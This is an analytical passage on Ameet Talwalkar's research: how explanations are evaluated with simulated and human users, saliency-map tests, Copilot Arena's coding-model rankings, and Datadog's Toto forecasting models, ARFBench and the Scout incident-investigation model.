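The human results for predicting outputs came from an earlier study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal. For each of the other two use cases, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned 20 to each condition. Participants answered 15 practice questions with feedback, then 15 test questions without it. In both studies, people did significantly better with the explanations that had done best in simulation than with the others. The evidence from Hase and Bansal's study is weaker because the margins of error for LIME and for no explanation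 overlap. Three use cases are also a small sample for judging a general screening method.

A simulated user may perform differently from real people. With LIME, the simulated user answered nearly every price question correctly, while people got about three in ten wrong. In pilot studies, people struggled when items had three or more measurements, so the final study used two. When the instructions described the importance scores in more detail, many participants mistakenly concluded that a positive score for length meant a longer item would cost more. The team shortened the description so that people would learn from the feedback instead.

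Chen and colleagues replied that the simulation measures only whether the information needed for the task is present. They intended it to help researchers drop unpromising explanations before a study with people, which is still necessary. This defence is reasonable, because if a simulated user cannot work out the answer from SHAP scores after 1,000 examples, a person with 15 practice questions probably can't either.

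Poor accuracy does not always rule out an explanation, because the simulated user may be the cause. In the data-fault task, the team tried a different network design with SHAP scores from 100 records. Accuracy fell from 99.8% to 57.9%, and recovered only with 4.5 times as much training data. A researcher who tried only the second design might have wrongly rejected SHAP.

### Saliency maps and biology

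The most common explanations for images are saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affected a model's output. Researchers often test these maps by checking whether they mark the object that the model is supposed to recognise. But if the model identifies baseball bats by detecting players and gloves, this test would count a faithful map as wrong, because the map should mark the players and gloves instead of the bat.

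Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, avoided this problem by building models whose reasoning they knew. They generated small black images containing up to three white objects: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. They labelled the images by a rule, such as "yes if both boxes are present", and trained a network on them. Then they checked that the network followed the rule by testing it on new images with every combination of objects. Under this rule, a good map should mark the boxes and ignore the letter. They counted a map as successful if more than half of the importance it assigned fell on the relevant objects.

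They tested ten leading methods on seven rules. On the two simple rules, where only one object mattered, most methods succeeded on average, though adding irrelevant objects to an image made the maps worse. On the five complex rules, which involved several objects, average scores dropped. Only one method succeeded on every combination of objects for a complex rule, and only for one of the five. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, marked essentially every object regardless of the rule, so a user could not have told which rule the model followed.

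Kim and colleagues argued that their results are roughly a best case, because letters and boxes are far simpler than real photographs. A further experiment supports this. When they replaced the black background with pictures of baseball stadiums, the scores fell again, and every method's worst results were well below the threshold even on the simple rules.

Biologists rarely know the rule in advance, since they often use explanations to discover it. A model might predict a gene's activity from its DNA sequence, and researchers then ask which parts of the sequence mattered to the prediction. *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, Nature Methods, 2024) describes three common mistakes in such work.

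- Researchers rely on one explanation method, although different methods often disagree about the same prediction.
- They stop at raw importance scores. A score for each letter of DNA means little until further analysis finds the patterns that recur in high-scoring regions.
- They show only the examples that match known biology.

The article recommends comparing several methods with different settings, measuring agreement with known biology across the whole dataset, and checking whether the scores stay stable when the model or data change slightly. As a good example, it cites the developers of BPNet, a model of how proteins bind to DNA, who reported all 51 sequence patterns their analysis found. Where little is known about the biology, only laboratory experiments can settle whether an explanation is right.

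Chen and colleagues also considered large language models and similar networks trained on biological sequences. Some researchers explain these networks by their attention weights, which set how much each part of the input counts towards the result, but it is disputed whether the weights reveal the model's reasoning. A language model can also explain its output in words, but the explanation may not match its internal workings. They suggested that this might even be an advantage if a biologist wants new hypotheses to test.

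Williams (2024), in the university news story *CMU Researchers Outline Promises, Challenges of Understanding AI for Biological Discovery*, traced the article to Chen's earlier criticism that the field paid too little attention to use cases. Talwalkar told the university that the field held "great promise" for helping users understand predictions, but that it "has yet to deliver turnkey solutions".

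### Copilot Arena

Coding assistants raise a similar problem, because developers use them in an editor on their own half-finished programs, while the usual benchmarks are fixed sets of short problems with automatic tests. Talwalkar had already worked on *The RealHumanEval*, a study of programmers using six language models, but newer models soon overtook those six. Copilot Arena was designed to keep collecting judgements as new models came out. Talwalkar wrote in March 2025 that the aim was to evaluate coding models in "realistic, interactive environments", and credited Wayne Chi and Valerie Chen with leading the work. They built it with the Berkeley team behind Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers.

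Copilot Arena is a free extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. When a developer pauses, the extension sends the code to two models and shows both completions, one above the other. The developer presses Tab to accept the top one or Shift-Tab to accept the bottom one, or ignores both and keeps typing. Each acceptance counts as a vote. The extension puts the completions in random order, and it waits until both are ready so that a faster model gains no advantage.

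*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two practical obstacles. The first was that people voted less often when they had to wait, so the team chose faster pairs of models more often, which cut the median delay from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. The second was that developers often need code in the middle of a file, and chat models were bad at inserting it, repeating existing lines or getting the formatting wrong. The team told the models to repeat a little of the surrounding code on purpose, then removed the overlap automatically. On a standard test, this raised the success rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 56% to 73%, and that of Llama 3.1 70B from 7% to 49%.

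To turn votes into a ranking, the team used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$. The probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C equally often. The formula multiplies the odds, so A should beat C at 2.25 to 1, or about 69% of the time. Votes on one pair therefore help rank the others. Finding the strengths that best fit all the votes is a logistic regression, the kind of calculation MLI had spread across a cluster.

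In three months, Copilot Arena served over 4.5 million suggestions from ten models and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users. That is about one vote for every 390 suggestions, so the ranking of the models is based on a small fraction of what developers saw.

Users chose the top completion 86% of the time. Because the order is random, this does not favour any one model, but it hides much of the difference between models. If the 86% share held for every pair of models, even a model that always won from the top position would win only 28% of the time from the bottom, or 64% overall. Chi and colleagues found that people took a median of six seconds to accept the top completion and nine to accept the bottom one, which suggests that they were not pressing Tab automatically.

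DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, closely followed by Codestral. The team compared this ranking with those from other evaluations using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, 0.48 with its general ranking, and between −0.15 and 0.10 with three fixed benchmarks. Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Coder tended to do better on the benchmarks than with Copilot Arena's users.

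These correlations are imprecise because they are based on ten models at most. With ten models, even 0.62 is slightly too low to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The results fit the idea that fixed benchmarks fail to measure what developers care about, but do not establish it.

Chi and colleagues attributed the differences to the work people were doing. Their users wrote in 103 programming languages, while each of the three benchmarks covered one. Only 18% of the code involved the kind of algorithm problem common in coding competitions. Between such problems and ordinary website or server code, 31% of the win rates between models changed substantially, compared with 7% between Python and other languages. The team suggested that some models, especially small ones, had seen too many competition problems in training. Chance may also explain part of the gap, because an average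 pair of models had about 260 votes, of which roughly 50 would involve algorithm problems.

A vote is also only a partial measure of usefulness, because it records which completion a developer preferred after a few seconds, and the code may later prove wrong. The team proposed tracking how much accepted code stays in the program. They acknowledged that showing two suggestions, with a longer wait, differs from ordinary use, and that they could not include GitHub Copilot, the best-known assistant, because they had no access to its model.

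Newer models have since replaced all ten, and assistants now often write or change whole programs. Talwalkar's group has also moved toward studying such assistants. Csauthors.net's list of his 2025 papers includes *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, which has case studies of software agents, and *Code with Me or for Me?*, on how greater automation changes developers' work.

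## Datadog: building models for one domain

Datadog sells an online service that companies use to monitor their websites, apps and servers. Its field is observability, which means working out what is happening inside running software from the data it emits. This data includes logs, which are text records of events, and traces, which follow a single request, such as a payment, through every program that handles it. It also includes metrics, which are numbers recorded at regular intervals, such as processor load, the share of requests that fail or the time a page takes to load. Engineers use metrics to notice faults and predict problems, such as a disk filling up.

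Talwalkar joined Datadog in February 2025 to lead a new research laboratory, according to IT Ops Query's podcast interview *Datadog AI researcher teaches time-series models new tricks* (2025). He kept his post at Carnegie Mellon. When Datadog (2025) announced the laboratory's first results, it explained that Datadog AI Research works on problems in observability and security, publishes its findings and helps product teams use them. Its staff are mainly in New York and Paris. In Datadog's *Ameet Talwalkar on Building the AI Research Lab* (May 2026), he described the aim as "getting our research over the wall and into production". He is still chief scientist. His Datadog biography lists both that post and the one at Carnegie Mellon, and a Datadog press release of 30 June 2026 quoted him as chief scientist.

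### The argument for specialisation

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then apply to many tasks. The best-known ones work with text and images, but by 2024 researchers had also built them for DNA, satellite pictures and time series (measurements ordered by time). In a talk at Columbia University on 10 April 2025, "AI Needs Specialization to Generalize", Talwalkar argued that such models were not specialised enough. He said researchers should fit the problem they set, the model, the data they collect and the evaluation to the final task. The talk, which Columbia's *Foundations Seminar* (2025) summarises, extended his argument about use cases from testing a method to designing it.

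He began with a study by his own group, *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024). It compared specialized foundation models, meaning those for any field other than ordinary text and images, with supervised models trained only on data from the task at hand. Many earlier papers had compared new foundation models only with one another.

For DNA and satellite images, the team used DASHA, a workflow that starts with a convolutional network, a standard design for image recognition whose layers slide small filters over the input. DASHA chooses the size of each filter and the spacing between the points the filter reads. For example, a filter that reads every fourth point can cover nine positions with three readings. ASHA, the search algorithm from Talwalkar's Determined AI years, then chooses the training hyperparameters.

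For time series, the team used autoregression, a method about a century old. It predicts the next value from a weighted sum of the last $p$ values:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = c + a_1x_t + a_2x_{t-1} + \dots + a_px_{t-p+1}$$

Standard software usually tries values of $p$ only up to about five. With hourly data, a forecast for 9 a.m. then cannot use the previous day's 9 a.m. figure, which requires a $p$ of at least 24. The team's version, Auto-AR, allows up to 512. It first tests whether to model the values themselves or the changes between them, then chooses $p$ by a criterion that penalises extra weights.

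| Field | Tasks | Measure | Best foundation model | Supervised workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 18 | Average score, higher is better | 0.725 (Caduceus) | 0.761 (DASHA) |
| Satellite images | 9 | Average score, higher is better | 78.8 (DOFA) | 77.9 (DASHA) |
| Time series | 28 | Average error, lower is better | 0.538 (TTM) | 0.551 (Auto-AR) |

The supervised workflow won on DNA and lost narrowly in the other two fields. Xu and colleagues wrote in their introduction that tuned autoregression matches or beats every open forecasting model. This slightly overstates the result, because TTM's average error was 2% lower. But Auto-AR has at most 513 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while the foundation models had between one million and 385 million. The whole Auto-AR procedure also took less than a third as long as adapting any of them once. With only a fifth of the training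 data, a setting where foundation models should have their biggest advantage, no more than two of them beat the supervised workflow in any field.

Talwalkar blamed these results on the way researchers had built the models, though one could also take them as a case against building such models at all, at least where there are enough data to train on. Most researchers used what the paper calls "lift-and-shift", taking a design for text or images and adapting it only slightly. The baselines, by contrast, did well after some fitting to the data. DASHA consistently selected different filters for different DNA tasks, and autoregression became competitive once it used a long enough stretch of past data.

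This only partly supports his view. None of the experiments compared a slightly adapted foundation model with a thoroughly adapted one, so they could not show that more specialisation would help. DASHA's starting networks came from image recognition. The study was better evidence that the existing models were weak than that Talwalkar knew how to improve them.

Observability is a good field for testing the remedy because supervised learning is impractical there. A large system can produce millions or billions of separate metrics, too many to train and maintain a complex model for each. Auto-AR is a partial exception because it can train on just the 512 measurements before a forecast. Trained that way, it was competitive for short-range forecasts with every foundation model in the comparison except an early, unreleased version of Datadog's Toto.

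### Toto

Datadog had begun work on Toto before Talwalkar arrived. In May 2025, the laboratory released an open version with 151 million parameters, together with BOOM, a benchmark made of observability metrics. *This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja et al., 2025) describes both. Toto makes "zero-shot" forecasts, meaning that it can continue a series it has never seen, without further training. It divides the series into patches of 64 measurements and uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each patch from the earlier ones.

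Monitoring data are hard for general forecasters partly because their level can change abruptly. Forecasters normally rescale a series by its average and spread, but calculating these from the whole series during training would reveal the values the model has to predict. TimesFM, an earlier model, avoided this by using only the first patch, or segment, of the series. If a service gets 100 requests a second in the first patch and 10,000 in the second, that scale is far too low from then on. Toto recalculates the scale at every patch from the data so far. Its running average here is 5,050 after the second patch and keeps rising if the heavy traffic continues.

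Metrics also come in large related groups, such as one series for each server. The median entry in BOOM has 60 series, while the median in GIFT-Eval, a general forecasting benchmark, has one. Toto reads up to 64 patches of each series, or 3,840 patches for 60 series. Comparing every patch with every other would take 14.7 million comparisons in each layer. Each of Toto's layers instead compares either patches within one series or different series at the same moment, which takes fewer than 250,000 comparisons. Eleven of the 12 layers compare patches within one series, because the team had found that a metric's own past usually matters more than the other series in its group.

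Finally, many metrics stay flat for long periods and then spike. Toto predicts a range of possible values with a probability for each, and bell curves made its training unstable because they give extreme values too little probability. The team used Student-T curves instead, which give extreme values more, and added a penalty that grows slowly with the size of the error. This penalty is about twice as large for an error of 10 as for an error of 1, compared with 100 times as large under the usual squared error.

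Toto's training data had 2.36 trillion measurements. Of these, 43% came from Datadog's monitoring of its own systems, and the rest were public or synthetic. None came from customers. BOOM has about 350 million measurements in 2,807 series, most of them groups of related metrics. Its data also come from Datadog, but from a separate staging environment, where engineers try out software before release.

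The table shows two kinds of error, both relative to a simple forecast that repeats the last cycle. A score of 1 means the model did no better than that forecast. Point error (MASE) measures the error in a single predicted value, and range error (CRPS) measures the error in the whole predicted range.

| Method | BOOM, point | BOOM, range | GIFT-Eval, point | GIFT-Eval, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
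| Toto | 0.617 | 0.375 | 0.673 | 0.437 |
| Moirai (best size) | 0.710 | 0.428 | 0.785 | 0.506 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 0.725 | 0.447 | 0.680 | 0.465 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 0.824 | 0.736 | 0.964 | 0.770 |

On BOOM, Toto's point error was 13% lower than the next best model's. On GIFT-Eval, its lead was only about 1%, and another model, TEMPO, had a slightly lower range error. Toto's lead was large in its own field and small elsewhere, as expected from Talwalkar's argument.

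The comparison has two weaknesses, though. Toto's training data included metrics from Datadog, which also supplied the test, so some of Toto's lead may be specific to Datadog's software. Another company's metrics would be a harder test. The main results also leave out Auto-AR. Their only classical methods are Auto-ARIMA and two similar tools, although Talwalkar's group had shown six months earlier that Auto-ARIMA is a weak baseline because its lookback is so short.

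*TelecomTS* (2025), which introduces another observability dataset, criticises BOOM for removing metric names and rescaling values to protect privacy. An engineer would read a spike in failed log-ins differently from a spike in page views, but BOOM's data does not show which metric has spiked.

### Toto 2.0 and ARFBench

Toto 2.0 followed in spring 2026, in five sizes from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. In *Toto 2.0*, Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether forecasting models improve reliably with size, as language models do. On BOOM and GIFT-Eval, each size ranked above the next smaller one. The 22-million-parameter version beat the original Toto with a seventh of the parameters. On TIME, a benchmark of recent data that other models are unlikely to have trained on, Toto 2.0 models took the top three places, although the 313-million-parameter version ranked slightly above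 the 1-billion-parameter one.

Toto 2.0 is in some ways less specialised than the earlier version. The Student-T curves became unstable in larger models, so the team replaced them with a method already standard among leading forecasters. Toto 2.0 predicts nine levels. The outcome should fall below the first level 10% of the time, below the second 20% of the time, and so on up to 90%. For the 90% level, training penalises an outcome 10 above the forecast by 9 points and an outcome 10 below it by 1 point, so the forecast rises until about nine in ten outcomes fall below it. Toto 2.0 also predicts many patches at once, which is faster and stops errors from building up.

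The team also changed the training data. They used a Bayesian method, the kind of search Hyperband had competed with, to try different mixtures on a small model with 10 million parameters. They kept the best mixture, which had 42.5% Datadog metrics, 57.5% synthetic data and no public data. Khwaja and colleagues argue that Toto 2.0's results on public benchmarks are therefore a strong test of whether it works in unfamiliar fields. That is mostly fair, but they chose the mixture and other settings based on scores on GIFT-Eval's validation data, so the TIME result is cleaner evidence.

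Xu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that time series had not yet had its "BERT moment". BERT, a Google language model from 2018, beat supervised methods so clearly that researchers in its field switched to foundation models. In December 2025 Datadog took part in a workshop on whether that moment had come for time series, and named Talwalkar in its announcement. The Toto 2.0 paper, which he co-wrote, suggests that it came with the first Toto and its contemporaries, but notes that classical methods still extend simple patterns more cleanly. On artificial waves, even the largest Toto 2.0 model lost some of the pattern over 8,192 steps, whereas a well-fitted seasonal model would have continued it.

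Khwaja and colleagues list unsolved problems, including how to evaluate models in a way that tracks practical value. BOOM measures forecasting error, but a better forecast may not help an engineer find a fault. They also write that treating Datadog's metrics as ordinary time series discards much of the information in them, and they plan to design future models around these metrics.

*ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to an engineer's work. It contains 750 multiple-choice questions about 63 real failures at Datadog. The easiest ask whether a graph contains an anomaly. Others ask when it began or how large it was, and the hardest ask whether anomalies in two sets of metrics are related and which came first. An AI model drafted answers from the graphs and the chat messages engineers sent during each failure, and the researchers checked and corrected them.

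| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each type of question | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, further trained | 56.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.7% |
| Toto joined to Qwen3-VL | 63.9% |
| Two researchers who were not observability experts | 69.7% |
| Two observability experts | 72.7% |

The laboratory's entry combined the first Toto with Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads text and images. Its lead over GPT-5 is well within the margin of error, and GPT-5 did better on a second measure that gives rare answers equal weight. The comparison with Qwen3-VL alone is more informative. That model scored seven points lower after training on the same examples, which suggests Toto contributed something the graphs did not. The human scores are rough, since each person answered only a quarter of the questions.

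People and models also made different mistakes. A hypothetical judge who always chose the better of an expert's answer and a model's would score 87.2%, which is an upper limit on what the pair could achieve.

### Scout

On 30 June 2026 Datadog bought Adaptive ML, a start-up whose software helps companies adapt open models by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Adaptive ML's staff joined Talwalkar's laboratory. In *Datadog acquires Adaptive ML*, Lê-Quôc argued that ready-made models are rarely enough for complex problems in one field. Talwalkar said the laboratory was using Datadog's data and expertise "to build specialized agents and models" (Datadog, 2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using other software.

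In October 2026, Datadog introduced Scout 1.0, a model that investigates software failures. According to Sugue (2026), in *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks*, the company started from an existing language model, GLM-5.3 Flash, and trained it by reinforcement learning in simulated investigations. Datadog built the simulations from past failures with known causes, leaving out customer data. Scout learned to query measurements, test competing explanations and support its conclusions with evidence.

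Datadog tested Scout on AlertEval, its own collection of real alerts whose causes engineers had written down. In the comparison below, the bracketed words are settings for how much computation a model spends on a problem.

| Scout setting | Compared with | Result | Scout's estimated running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | GPT-6.1 Sol (high), Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | Matched | 3 to 8 times lower |
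| Medium | Fable (medium) | Comparable | 12 times lower |
| Medium | Astra (medium) | Comparable | 19 times lower |
| Extra high | Fable (extra high) | Matched | 4 times lower |

Sugue reports no accuracy percentages, so results described as "matched" could differ slightly, and it is unclear how often any of these models finds the right cause. The running costs exclude training Scout. On a second benchmark, SREGym, which came from outside Datadog, Scout's medium setting beat both its base model and the larger GLM-5.3, and its high setting was competitive with the leading models at half their cost or less.

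Scout is therefore a different kind of evidence from Toto, because a general language model supplies most of its ability and Datadog did not design a new network for it. Its specialised parts are the task, training data, tools and tests, which cover three of Talwalkar's four points and some of the fourth. The gain so far is mainly lower cost, which matters because each investigation calls the model many times and a cheaper model can check more alerts.

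The laboratory contributed to Scout, though how much is unclear. *AI Research Scientist*, a current Datadog job advertisement for the laboratory, lists Scout among its work, alongside Toto 2.0 and Bits AI, but does not specify Talwalkar's role. Adaptive ML's contribution is also uncertain, because Scout came out less than four months after the purchase and Datadog says it built its own training system from open-source tools.

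In October, only Datadog's own teams and a small group of customers were using Scout. On 30 November, the company announced that it had built Scout into Bits AI, its set of agents for engineers, and that an average investigation cost a tenth of what it had when the product first launched, according to EconoTimes' *Datadog Expands Bits AI, Adds AI Control Plane as Shares Rise 3.22%* (2026). Some of that saving may predate Scout.

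### His forecasts about agents

In the June 2025 podcast, Talwalkar predicted that AI agents would change observability and the way people interact with computers. A month earlier, he had said that the lab would help build tools that "transform how engineers work".

The forecast about observability has largely come true, at least at Datadog. By June 2026 its agents for failures, code and security had carried out hundreds of thousands of investigations for customers. An engineer at DelightRoom said in a comment published by Datadog that most investigations were over before staff opened their laptops. Datadog chose that comment for publicity, and it does not measure how much time the agents save. Having an agent respond first to every alert is still a long-term aim.

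The November release also included tools for monitoring what an agent is doing, limiting what it may do and letting a person step in. His forecast about how people use computers in general is too broad to judge from one company's products.
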